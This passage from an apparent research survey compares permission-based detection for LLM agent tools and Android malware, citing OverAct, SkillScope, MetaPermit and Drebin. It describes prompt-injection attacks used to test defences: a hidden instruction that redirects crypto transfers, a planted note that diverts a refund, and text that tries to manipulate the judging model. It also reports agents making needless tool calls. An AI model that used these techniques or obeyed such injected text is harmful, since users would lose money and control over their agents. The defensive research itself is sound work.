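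#### OverAct's test of permission lists

Limits can also restrain an agent that nobody has attacked. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 harmless requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. For each request, they had determined the smallest set of tools needed to do what the user literally asked. For example, a request for the balance of a current account needs one tool, but an agent may also fetch the user's transactions and cards.

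They compared the models' ordinary behaviour with five instructions added to the prompt. The figures are averages over the seven models:

| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 |
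| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 |

Without a list, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. With an exact list, they made almost none and still called 95% of the tools they needed. OverAct uses the 95% figure to measure task completion, but it covers only whether the agent called the right tools, not whether it used them correctly or gave the user a good answer. The last row understates how useful asking the user questions is, because the test ended before the user could reply.

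Exact lists are hard to produce in practice. The study's lists came from the answer key. Adding tools that the task did not need increased the models' unnecessary calls roughly in proportion, so even a slightly too generous list loses part of the benefit. The lists were also instructions in a prompt, and nothing enforced them. Honest requests gave the models no reason to disobey the lists, but an injected instruction might.

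Human judges reviewed 340 of the unnecessary calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. They considered 93% unwanted after precise requests, compared with 64% after vague ones. A strict list would therefore sometimes stop an agent from doing what the user wanted but did not state.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no answer key. The agent links each planned call to particular words in the request and removes any call it cannot justify. On vaguer requests to four of the models, this reduced tools called per tool needed from 2.28 to 1.68. The share of needed tools that the agent called also fell, from 0.94 to 0.89. When the agent had to justify its calls but not remove any, it called more tools than before.

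### Harm inside the limit

The main reply to this view is that a permission limit still allows every harmful act within it. In one attack that AgentBound failed to stop, a time server's tool description hid an instruction telling the agent to send all cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The user's wallet server then contacted its usual service and made a transfer, as its permissions allowed, with only the recipient changed. In another case, an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the server needed access to the database for its normal work.

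A rule about the recipient, like those Progent uses, could have stopped the cryptocurrency transfer, but narrower rules still miss some attacks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot prevent attacks that need only the permissions required for the user's own task. For example, a seller may plant text that persuades a shopping agent to buy an inferior product from the list it was supposed to choose from. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillGuard* that about a fifth of injected attacks still succeeded when manifests for skills were enforced.

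Supporters can answer that limits reduce losses even when they don't prevent them. An agent that may spend at most $50 can make a bad purchase but cannot empty the account. An attempt to exceed a limit might also be a warning sign, since it shows what the agent tried to do rather than what it could do. But OverAct found that agents with no list often reached for unnecessary tools while serving honest users, so many of these warnings would reflect overreach rather than an attack.

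Limits help least when the user is the source of the harm. Progent's design assumes a benign user and builds its first policy from the user's request. If the stalker asks an agent to text the phone's location to a number, the correct policy allows the agent only to look up the location and text it to that number. The parent would get the same policy for the same request.

Shi, Du and colleagues propose dividing a score for the system's current trust in an agent by a score for the risk of an action. The agent acts freely if the result is high, asks the user if it is moderate and stops if it is low. The permission determines the risk score, while the trust score depends on where the agent's information came from and what the agent plans to do. The parent's and the stalker's requests have the same risk score, so the system could treat them differently only if it had other evidence about who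 was asking or why.

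## The view that permissions must be compared with the stated purpose

On the intermediate view, a permission is evidence of harm when it does not match the purpose it should serve, such as a torch app's request to read text messages. A checker therefore needs to know both the permissions and what the software or request is for.

Knowing the purpose can make the evidence much stronger. In this invented example, each column adds up to 100%:

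| | Malicious apps | Benign apps |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging app that reads texts | 10% | 18% |
| Other app that reads texts | 40% | 2% |
| App that does not read texts | 50% | 80% |

If a rule flags every app that reads text messages, it will flag 50% of malicious apps and 20% of benign ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of malware by 2.5. If the rule exempts apps whose stated purpose is messaging, it will flag 40% of malicious apps and 2% of benign ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 20. The total variation distance, which limits the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-positive rate, rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Adding the stated purpose can never lower this distance, because a detector can be built to ignore it.

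### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in 2004 to explain when a flow of information violates privacy. In her account, a flow is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not pass the same facts to the patient's employer. Five things matter: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it moves, such as in confidence or with consent. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

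The theory gives a precise account of how the parent's and the stalker's requests to text a phone's location differ:

| | Parent's request | Stalker's request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The parent, on the child's phone | The stalker, on the partner's phone |
| Recipient | The family | The stalker |
| Subject | The child | The partner |
| Type of information | Location | Location |
| Terms | A parent's care for a young child | No consent |

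Of the five, the permission set reveals only the type of information. The request adds a phone number, but not whose number it is.

Contextual integrity applies to information, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that deletes files or buys the wrong product. A checker can still use the same approach for those actions by assessing whether they suit the task and the people involved.

### Purposes in app descriptions

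The early Android methods took an app's purpose from its description in the store. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searched these descriptions for sentences that explain why an app needs a permission. A store could highlight these sentences for users, or warn users when there are none.

Searching for keywords is not enough. An invitation to "contact me" by email contains a keyword but gives no reason to read the user's address book. A sentence about sharing yoga exercises with friends by email does give a reason, without using the word "contact". The WHYPER program handles such cases in four steps:

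1. It splits the description into sentences and analyses their grammar.
2. It converts each sentence into a tree that links actions to things, such as "share" to "email".
3. It compares the tree with the things and actions that belong to the permission, which the researchers drew from Android's documentation for programmers. For contacts, the things include email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays.
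4. If a thing and its action both match, allowing for synonyms, it marks the sentence as an explanation. In the yoga example, "share" matches "send".

The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. They read all 9,953 sentences in the apps' descriptions and judged that 763 explained a permission. WHYPER marked 751 sentences, 622 of them correctly, for a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 81.5%. It missed a sentence about blowing into the microphone to put out a virtual candle, and it wrongly marked one about turning existing recordings into ringtones, which doesn't require the microphone.

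These figures measure how well WHYPER reads descriptions, not how well it finds malware. A false positive here means the program treats a permission as explained when it isn't, so an unjustified permission could pass. A missing explanation is also weak evidence for many permissions, because even honest developers rarely mention technical ones such as control of the phone's vibration.

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, did not look for an explanation of each permission. Their program, CHABADA, compares an app with others that have similar descriptions:

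1. The researchers collected popular free apps from Google's store in 2013 and kept 22,521 with usable descriptions and at least one sensitive function.
2. A statistical model found 30 topics in the descriptions by grouping words that often occur together, and linked each app to at most four topics.
3. A second program sorted the apps into 32 groups with similar mixtures of topics.
4. CHABADA listed each app's sensitive calls, meaning places in the code that use a function protected by a permission. It counted a call only if the app had also requested that permission.
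5. For each group, a model learned the usual pattern of calls and ranked the apps by how far they departed from it.

One guide to London restaurants was in the "navigation and travel" group, where location and internet access are normal. Unlike most of the group, it also read the phone's number and identifier and the user's accounts. It sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

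Gorla and colleagues used API calls rather than permissions because a single permission covers many functions and earlier studies had found that almost 30% of apps request more permissions than they use. CHABADA's results therefore support comparing an app's code with its purpose, but only indirectly support comparing its declared permissions with that purpose.

The researchers inspected the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in total, and judged 42 malicious, 20 dubious and 98 benign. In a second test, CHABADA flagged 56% of 172 known malicious apps and 16% of benign ones, without being trained on any malware. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that an app was malicious by 3.5. If 1% of apps were malicious, about 3% of flagged apps would be. Kirin's fixed rules, which don't use descriptions, raised the odds about tenfold on a different collection. The two results are not directly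 comparable, but they don't suggest that reading descriptions helps as much as it does in the invented example.

The malware samples came without descriptions. Many were altered copies of legitimate apps, so the researchers used the descriptions of matching apps in the store. The test is reasonable for malware hidden in a copied app, but it doesn't cover an attacker who writes a description to suit the attack.

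CHABADA also treats common behaviour as normal, whereas Nissenbaum's norms concern what is appropriate. Advertising libraries that collected personal data were so common among apps in the "money" group that CHABADA flagged two poker games for *not* accessing any personal data.

### Purposes in the user's request

An app's description has to cover everything the app is for, but an agent's user usually wants one thing at a time. For example, a skill called "deep-work" keeps a local record of the user's focused work sessions. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the agent needs to read that record. The skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to share it.

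Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who describe this case in *SkillScope*, compare a skill's actions first with its declared function and then with the user's task. They call a sensitive action over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. Their system works as follows:

1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and the links between them.
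2. A language model compares each action with the skill's description. It keeps those that look excessive, or that may be acceptable for some tasks but not others.
3. The model writes user requests that should lead the agent to each suspect action.
4. An agent carries out every request twice in a closed environment, once normally and once with the suspect action removed or disabled.
5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the agent still achieved the user's goal without it.

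The team tested SkillScope on 200 skills that they had labelled by hand. It flagged 95 of the 100 skills with over-privileged actions and 6 of the other 100. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 94.53%. The results for individual actions show how much the user's task adds to the declared function:

| Comparison | Over-privileged actions flagged | Other actions flagged | Precision |
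|---|---|---|---|
| Declared function only | 281 of 289 | 129 of 1,824 | 68.54% |
| Declared function, then task | 279 of 289 | 21 of 1,824 | 93.00% |

Checking the task removed 108 false alarms and missed only two more over-privileged actions. The table makes the declared function look somewhat weaker than it is, because the first comparison is designed to keep doubtful actions for the second to resolve.

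Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of repairing the skills. When they deleted the over-privileged actions, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they allowed each action only for tasks that called for it, the agent completed all 249 and took over-privileged actions in 54 cases, down from 472. The same action was often necessary for one task and excessive for another, which strongly supports judging permissions by purpose. However, the agent has to interpret the new conditions itself, and it sometimes overlooked them.

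SkillScope also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills as over-privileged, though this does not necessarily mean they are malicious. The team checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed about 94%, after weighting the sample to represent all flagged skills. This implies far fewer false alarms than the roughly 4,000 that would result if the test's 6% false-positive rate applied to all the public skills. One likely reason is that the public skills averaged about one action each, compared with about eleven in the test skills, so there were fewer opportunities for error.

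SkillScope examines a skill before the user relies on it. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, instead check each tool call just before the agent makes it. A language model answers five questions, choosing from a fixed set of answers:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| How clear is the user's goal? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
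| How risky is it? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as optional support, not at all |
| Do the details of the call fit the request? | Yes, no |

Fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. They deny any call if the user wants no action, the goal cannot be understood, the tool does not serve the goal, or the details do not fit. They also deny a high-risk call if the goal is ambiguous or the tool is helpful but optional. They allow the remaining low-risk calls, and high-risk calls that a clear goal requires.

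Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to pay Eve instead. Both payments need the same permission, so a detector can't distinguish them by permission alone. It can distinguish them by comparing the recipient with Alice's request, because she asked the agent to pay Bob.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 prompt-injection cases with each of two language models. With Qwen3-235B, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 26.49% to zero, but the share of user tasks completed also fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, successful attacks fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and completed tasks from 62.77% to 53.92%. The researchers found that in the six attacks still counted as successful, the agent had only mentioned the attacker's target in its reasoning and had not acted on it.

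They also compared MetaPermit with a simpler check, in which the same model directly allows or denies each call. These results come from a smaller sample of cases:

| Model and method | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, questions and rules | 0.20% | 45.66% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, direct verdict | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B, questions and rules | 0.00% | 29.25% |
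| Qwen3-235B, direct verdict | 0.25% | 12.75% |

The largest difference is in the tasks completed with Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues credit the fixed questions, stating that the two methods differ only in the form of the output. But their published prompts differ in other ways. The five-question prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain injected instructions and an explanation of how to treat them. The direct-verdict prompt only briefly describes the risks, without that warning. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions and rules and how much from better instructions.

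The rules made decisions somewhat more stable. The researchers submitted each of 50 calls 20 times. MetaPermit reached the same decision every time for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the direct verdict. The model gave the same five answers every time for only 6% of the calls, so the rules sometimes produced the same decision even when the answers varied. For the other 58% of calls, MetaPermit allowed the call on some runs and denied it on others.

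In another test, the team gave the model 95 malicious calls together with text that revealed the allow rule and asked for favourable answers. MetaPermit denied all 95 calls. The text made the risk answer favourable for 16.8% of them, but it never did so for the answer on whether the details fitted the user's request.

### Purposes that an attacker can choose

Whoever writes a malicious app or skill also writes its description, and can choose a purpose that fits the permissions. If malware authors in the invented example present all their text-reading apps as messaging apps, the rule that exempts messaging apps catches no malware. The ceiling then falls from 0.38 to 0.32, close to the 0.30 available without knowing the purpose.

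Gorla and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in CHABADA. If the restaurant guide had described its data collection openly, CHABADA would have grouped it with advertising apps, where it would not have stood out. Pandita and colleagues accept that developers can lie and did not try to detect lies. Even an app with a true description can misuse its permissions, since a voice notes app has a good reason to use the microphone and can still eavesdrop.

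Lying about an app's purpose has drawbacks for the developer. A torch app that presents itself as a messaging app loses the people who wanted a torch. Pandita and colleagues add that a false description gives the store a reason to remove the app and might even support a criminal case.

A store could also write the description instead of the developer. *Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps* (2015) presented a prototype that analyses a submitted app's behaviour and describes it in ordinary language. A description derived from an app's behaviour will match that behaviour even if the behaviour is harmful, so somebody still has to judge whether the app should behave that way.

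Taking the purpose from the user's request avoids this problem only if the user is honest, which MetaPermit and Progent both assume. The stalker's request is risky, but MetaPermit's rules would allow it because the goal is clear, the tools serve that goal and the phone number is the one in the request. SkillScope's definition would also class the text message as authorised and necessary. The stalker could make the request more plausible by adding "so that my family can find me", and it would be just as harmful.

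Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that develops over several steps. Shi, Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, which looks harmless, and later deletes them.

### Honest tasks that look like mismatches

CHABADA flagged the SoundCloud music app because it can record audio. Users record their own music to share it, but few other apps in its group need the microphone. CHABADA also flagged an app that uses the user's location and calendar to decide when to switch a phone between ringing and vibrating. Both apps were described accurately. A program that looks for explanations of permissions, as WHYPER does, might have cleared them because it doesn't require an app to resemble the others in its group.

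Agents face the same difficulty with open-ended tasks. Three of the seven areas in MetaPermit's tests contain longer tasks in which instructions from third parties can be useful. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.11% to 9.33% in shopping, from 61.00% to 14.80% in daily life and from 69.11% to 19.22% on GitHub, but increased it from 65.18% to 77.11% in office work.

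One of MetaPermit's instructions may explain part of the loss. It tells the model that a detail does not fit if it appears only in tool results and is not necessary for the user's original request. This helps block payments to Eve's account. But a user who asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox may want it to act on addresses, amounts and names that are not in the request, and the model has to work out which are necessary.

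Explaining a denial can help an agent complete some legitimate tasks that it would otherwise fail. When MetaPermit blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then correct the call or ask the user. Ma and colleagues tested this in 70 attack cases that led to denials. The agent completed 60% of the user tasks when it received explanations and 50% when MetaPermit blocked calls silently.

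## How permission-based detection of Android malware has performed

Android malware detection is the longest-running test of whether permissions are a useful warning sign. Kirin used fixed rules, and the rarity scores that followed it learned only from ordinary apps. Most later systems are classifiers, programs that learn from apps already labelled malicious or benign. The best found well over 90% of the malware in their tests and flagged few benign apps. However, these classifiers use much more than permissions, and many of the tests were easier than real use.

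### Classifiers that use only permissions

*Analysis of Bayesian Classification based Approaches for Android Malware Detection* (Yerima, Sezer and McWilliams, 2014) compared 1,000 malicious apps with 1,000 benign ones from categories such as games, finance and health. The malicious apps came from 49 families, which are groups of malware with a common origin. The study checked each app's manifest for 131 standard Android permissions.

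Six permissions were among the ten most requested in both the benign and malicious groups: internet access, viewing the network state, viewing the Wi-Fi state, writing to external storage, reading the phone's status and identity, and starting when the phone boots. (The paper's text lists only four of these as shared, but its counts put all six in both top tens.) The clearest difference was in the permissions to read, write, send and receive text messages, which were all in the malicious top ten but not in the benign top twenty.

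| Permission | Malicious apps (of 1,000) | Benign apps (of 1,000) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read text messages | 591 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Read phone status and identity | 888 | 388 | 0.21 |
| Send text messages | 443 | 24 | 0.21 |
| View Wi-Fi state | 546 | 176 | 0.11 |
| Start at boot | 497 | 180 | 0.08 |
| Write to external storage | 651 | 471 | 0.02 |
| Use the camera | 18 | 85 | 0.02 |
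| Internet access | 939 | 856 | 0.01 |

Information gain measures how much knowing whether an app requests a permission reduces uncertainty about whether the app is malware. In a collection that is half malware, that uncertainty starts at one bit. Knowing whether an app requests permission to read text messages removes a third of it on average, while knowing whether it requests internet access removes almost none.

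A permission can be informative even when it is common in both malicious and benign apps. Most malicious apps asked to read the phone's status, but so did many benign ones, so a request raised the odds of malware by a factor of only 2.3. The lack of a request was stronger evidence, because only 11% of malicious apps didn't ask, compared with 61% of benign ones. It cut the odds of malware to less than a fifth of their previous value. A request for camera access was a mild sign that an app was benign.

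Yerima and his co-authors ranked the permissions by information gain and used the highest-ranked ones in a Bayesian classifier. For each app, the classifier adds up one log-likelihood ratio per selected permission, based on whether the app requests it. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the classifier on 1,600 apps and tested it on the other 400.

| Permissions used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
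|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 70.1% | 3.2% |
| Top 10 | 84.4% | 4.6% |
| Top 15 | 84.3% | 6.6% |
| Top 20 | 77.4% | 6.8% |
| Ranks 16 to 20 only | 42.9% | 8.9% |

Using the top ten permissions worked better than using twenty, possibly because the longer list counts overlapping evidence more than once. With the top ten, a flag multiplied the odds that an app was malware by about 18. This is better than Kirin's factor of ten, but the two were tested on different apps.

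Extracting permissions was also fast, taking about a minute for 516 apps, compared with more than 22 minutes for extracting 58 properties of their code. Yerima and colleagues contrast their results with those of PUMA, an earlier permission-only classifier tested on 249 malicious apps. PUMA detected up to 92% of malware, but with a false-positive rate of 21%.

Later researchers shortened the list of permissions by other statistical methods or looked at pairs of permissions. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Concept Drift with Deprecated Permissions in Android Malware Detection*, ran a much larger test, with 41,382 malicious and 36,755 benign apps from 2008 to 2020. They recorded 166 permissions and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on a random four-fifths of the apps. They then removed certain kinds of permission:

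| Permissions used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 166 | 94.9% | 4.1% |
| Without the 10 deprecated ones | 94.3% | 4.4% |
| Without the 39 closed to third-party apps | 94.3% | 4.3% |
| Without the 9 restricted ones | 92.5% | 5.3% |

Deprecated permissions are those Google has withdrawn or replaced. Restricted ones, such as reading the call log, are now available only to system apps or apps Google has approved. The nine restricted permissions contributed more than the 39 closed ones, so the usefulness of a short list depends on which permissions it contains rather than how many.

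These are good results for a detector that uses only an app's list of permissions. But a false-positive rate of 4% means one false alarm for every 25 benign apps, and permission-only detectors catch much less malware when they are set to raise fewer false alarms.

### Drebin

The best-known Android malware classifier uses permissions as one kind of evidence among eight. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *DREBIN*, designed it to run on a phone, where it took about ten seconds to check an app. Drebin does not run the app. It reads the manifest and the code, and collects eight groups of features:

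| Group | Where Drebin finds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app asks for, such as the camera or GPS |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Every permission the app declares |
| App components | Manifest | Names of the app's screens and background services |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | System messages the app waits for, such as the end of start-up |
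| Restricted API calls | Code | Calls to functions that need a permission |
| Used permissions | Code | Permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Suspicious API calls | Code | Calls common in malware, such as running external commands |
| Network addresses | Code | Web addresses and server names |

Each feature is either present or absent, and the whole collection of apps contained about 545,000 different ones. Drebin gives every feature a weight *w* and adds up the weights of those that an app has:

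score(app) = the sum, over the features present in the app, of *w*

The classifier flags an app if its score exceeds a threshold. A linear support vector machine sets the feature weights by finding the boundary that separates malicious from benign training apps by the widest margin. Unlike a Bayesian classifier, it fits all the weights together, so it doesn't have to assume the features are independent.

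Because the score is a simple sum, Drebin can list the features that raised it most. The malware family FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers. On average, its five largest contributions were:

- a suspicious call to send a text message (1.12)
- permission to send text messages (0.84)
- use of the phone's telephony hardware (0.57)
- a restricted call to send a text message (0.52)
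- permission to read the phone's status and identity (0.50)

Four of the five concern text messages. They also overlap, because Android adds the telephony hardware to the manifest automatically when an app requests permission to use text messages.

Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from August 2010 to October 2012. They labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it, and excluded adware. They trained Drebin on a random two-thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. It detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

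The researchers also ran three permission-based methods on the same data: Kirin, Sarma and colleagues' rarity signals, and a version of Peng and colleagues' method that used all permissions. At the same 1% false-positive rate, these methods detected only 10% to 50% of the malware. Yerima's detection rates were higher, but they came with about three to seven times as many false alarms per benign app and were measured on a much smaller collection.

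Drebin had difficulty detecting malware families that were missing from its training data. Adding just ten examples of a family raised the average detection rate by more than 25%, since many members of a family are slightly altered copies of one another. Drebin also missed much of the Gappusin family even after training on it. Gappusin mainly downloads other malicious apps, so the original app contains little that looks harmful.

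Most of its false alarms were apps that used text messages and accessed sensitive data but had few features typical of benign software. Permission rules have the same ambiguity.

### What permissions added to other evidence

Permissions were the only feature group represented among the five strongest features for each of the twenty large malware families in Drebin's data. They were clearly relevant, but a feature can have a large weight and still duplicate information from other features.

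The experiments by Yerima and colleagues give a more direct comparison, because they tested permissions and code properties both separately and together. Each of these classifiers used 15 features:

| Features | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 84.3% | 6.6% | 0.943 |
| Code properties | 90.4% | 6.1% | 0.972 |
| Best of both | 90.9% | 5.1% | 0.977 |

Code properties worked better than permissions. Adding permissions to the code properties raised the detection rate by only half a percentage point, but it removed about one false alarm in six. In Sabbah and colleagues' larger, later collection, permissions alone gave an accuracy of 95.4%. Using all 489 features, including observed behaviour, raised accuracy to 98.0% and so cut the errors by more than half.

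In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Drebin and looked for the smallest set of features that still worked well. They used one collection of apps similar to the original and three newer ones, from 2017, 2018 and 2019. For the 2019 apps, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.908 with 19 features and 0.979 with all 1.2 million.

Four of those 19 features concern permissions. Three are permissions that the code both requests and uses: to keep the phone awake, to read its status and to list the user's accounts. The fourth, also for reading the phone's status, is the only declared permission that a checker could read from the manifest alone. Most of the other 15 features are calls in the code.

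In the collection similar to Drebin's original data, the most informative single feature was the permission to send text messages. It was requested by 53.4% of malicious apps and 4.3% of benign ones, so a request multiplied the odds that an app was malware by about 12. But when Daoudi and colleagues trained the classifier on this feature alone, it detected no malware.

The likely reason is that malware was rare. There were about 22 benign apps for every malicious one, so roughly 5,300 benign apps requested the permission, compared with 3,000 malicious ones. Flagging every app that requested it would have been wrong more often than right. A classifier that minimizes total errors would therefore flag nothing, even though the permission is good evidence of malware. The permission becomes useful in combination with other features, or if the user accepts more false alarms.

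Permissions are harder for an attacker to change than many of Drebin's other features, because Android enforces the list of permissions an app declares. At least about 89% of the features in each of the four collections were names of app components or network addresses, which developers choose freely. Daoudi's group took a malicious app that Drebin detected and renamed one of its screens. The app worked exactly as before, but Drebin no longer flagged it.

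### How rare malware affects precision

Drebin's false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but benign apps usually far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that 1 app in 1,000 is malicious and Drebin checks 100,000 apps:

- 100 apps are malicious, and Drebin flags 94 of them.
- 99,900 apps are benign, and Drebin flags 999 of them.
- It flags 1,093 apps in total, so its precision is 94/1,093, or 8.6%.

More than nine out of ten of Drebin's alarms would be false. To make half of them correct at the same detection rate, Drebin would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of its actual rate. With ten permissions, Yerima's classifier would be correct in 1.8% of its alarms on these apps.

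The share of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and it is low for Android apps as a whole. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected estimates of the share of malware that ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they adopted 10% for their own tests. The same detector has a very different precision at each of these shares:

| Share of apps that are malicious | Malicious apps flagged, per 100,000 checked | Benign apps flagged | Precision |
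|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | 999 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 940 | 990 | 48.7% |
| 4.3% (Drebin's test data) | 4,042 | 957 | 80.9% |
| 10% | 9,400 | 900 | 91.3% |
| 50% | 47,000 | 500 | 98.9% |

The right share of malware depends on where the detector is used. A company scanning everything in several app stores may encounter a lot of malware, while a careful user who installs well-known apps may encounter none for years. Arp and colleagues considered a 1% false-positive rate acceptable on a phone because the average American smartphone had 41 installed apps in 2012. At that rate, there would be about two false alarms for every five phones. The antivirus scanners in their comparison had false-positive rates between 0% and 0.3%.

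### Unrealistic test samples

The table also shows one way published scores can overstate performance. If half of the test apps are malicious, even a mediocre detector will have high precision. In Yerima's balanced sample, the classifier with ten permissions had a precision of 94.8%. If only 10% of apps were malicious, its precision would be 67% with the same detection and false-positive rates.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured this effect on Drebin and on MaMaDroid, a classifier that looks at which functions in an app's code call one another. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. After training on a sample with 90% malware, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 on a test sample with 90% malware and 0.45 on one with 10%. MaMaDroid's score fell from 0.96 to 0.30. The detection rate did not change, because the malicious test apps were the same, but the scores fell because there were more benign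 apps to flag by mistake.

MaMaDroid's original publication had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, and that figure came from a collection with 86% malware.

The dates of the apps also matter. Most researchers split their collection at random, as Arp, Yerima and Sabbah did in the tests above, so the training and test data both contain apps from every period. The classifier can then learn from malware that did not yet exist when some of the test apps appeared, which is impossible in real use.

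Members of a malware family resemble one another, so a classifier scores better when it is tested on families it trained on. In Yerima's collection, three families supplied 374 of the 1,000 malicious apps, and a random split almost certainly puts members of each in both the training and test data. In real use, the next attack may belong to a family that nobody has seen.

To measure the effect, Pendlebury's team kept the share of malware at 10% in both training and test data and changed only the dates:

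| Training and test data | Drebin's F1 score | MaMaDroid's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps older than test apps (realistic) | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the realistic test, the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's score fell by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half.

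The third row shows a subtler problem, which arises because researchers often take malware from an old collection and benign apps from a current store. A classifier can then score well by detecting how old an app is, for example from its use of recently introduced Android functions, without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

A realistic test can also change which classifier looks best. A neural network using Drebin's features did about as well as Drebin on a random split. Over the two later years, it averaged an F1 score of 0.64, against Drebin's 0.58. Drebin was better for the first few months, so the better choice depends on how often they are retrained.

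### Changes in permissions over time

Drebin and MaMaDroid both rely heavily on features other than permissions, so their decline does not show how quickly permission evidence goes out of date. Sabbah and colleagues examined this with their 166 permissions by training classifiers on apps from one year and testing them on apps from another, for 156 combinations of years between 2008 and 2020. Some of these tests used apps from before the training year, so the results show how much permission use differs between years rather than the effect of ageing alone.

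On a random split, the random forest was 95.4% accurate. When it was trained on apps from one year and tested on apps from another, its accuracy exceeded 94% in only 22 of the 156 combinations and fell below 50% in 34. Some of these extremes arose because certain years contained mostly malware and others mostly benign apps. With the two classes balanced, three combinations fell below 50% and 11 exceeded 94%.

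The training year made a large difference. In the balanced data, a classifier trained on 2013 apps averaged 88% on apps from other years. One trained on 2019 apps averaged 70%, and one trained on 2009 apps averaged 56%, little better than guessing.

Changes to Android are one possible cause. In 2014, Google deprecated GET_TASKS, a permission to see which other apps are running. Developers kept requesting it for years, but by 2019 its use had fallen sharply. A classifier trained on older apps would still give it weight. It would also have no weight for permissions introduced after its training data was collected. Android had 323 permissions when Sabbah's group wrote their paper, almost twice as many as in their data.

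However, removing the deprecated permissions did not solve the problem. The random forest exceeded 94% in only 10 combinations, compared with 11 before. Most of the loss must therefore have come from changes in how often malicious and benign apps requested the remaining permissions.

The researchers also used a statistical test to compare accuracy scores from different training years. The test found significant differences in 94 comparisons when deprecated permissions were excluded, up from 84 when they were included. The researchers describe this increase as better detection of change, but it could equally mean that the classifiers had become less consistent from year to year, since the experiment has no independent record of when real changes occurred.

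#### Retraining

Sabbah's group did not test retraining, but Daoudi and colleagues did so indirectly by training and testing Drebin within each of their newer collections. Its F1 scores were 0.928 for 2017, 0.925 for 2018 and 0.979 for 2019. The types of features Drebin uses, including permissions, therefore remained useful years later, provided the classifier was retrained.

These scores are also optimistic because they come from random splits within a year. The highest score should be read with particular caution because 79% of the malicious apps in the 2019 collection belonged to a single family, so a classifier that recognised only that family would detect most of the malware.

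Retraining also requires new labels, and Pendlebury's group cites evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app become stable only after about a year. Teams must therefore choose between training on old attacks and training on more wrong labels. *TESSERACT* (2024), the group's later and longer version of the work, concludes that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

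#### Whether malware now asks for less

Attackers can also respond to detection by requesting fewer permissions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* reports that, among 5,028 apps from Google's store, the number of malicious apps with permission for precise location fell from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023. The researchers suggest that malware authors were trying to avoid detection.

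The counts fell mainly because the sample shrank. The researchers found permissions in 110 malicious apps from 2019 but only 33 from 2023. The share of these apps that requested precise location rose slightly, from 92% to 94%. In 2023, the share among benign apps was 97%, so the permission barely distinguished the two groups.

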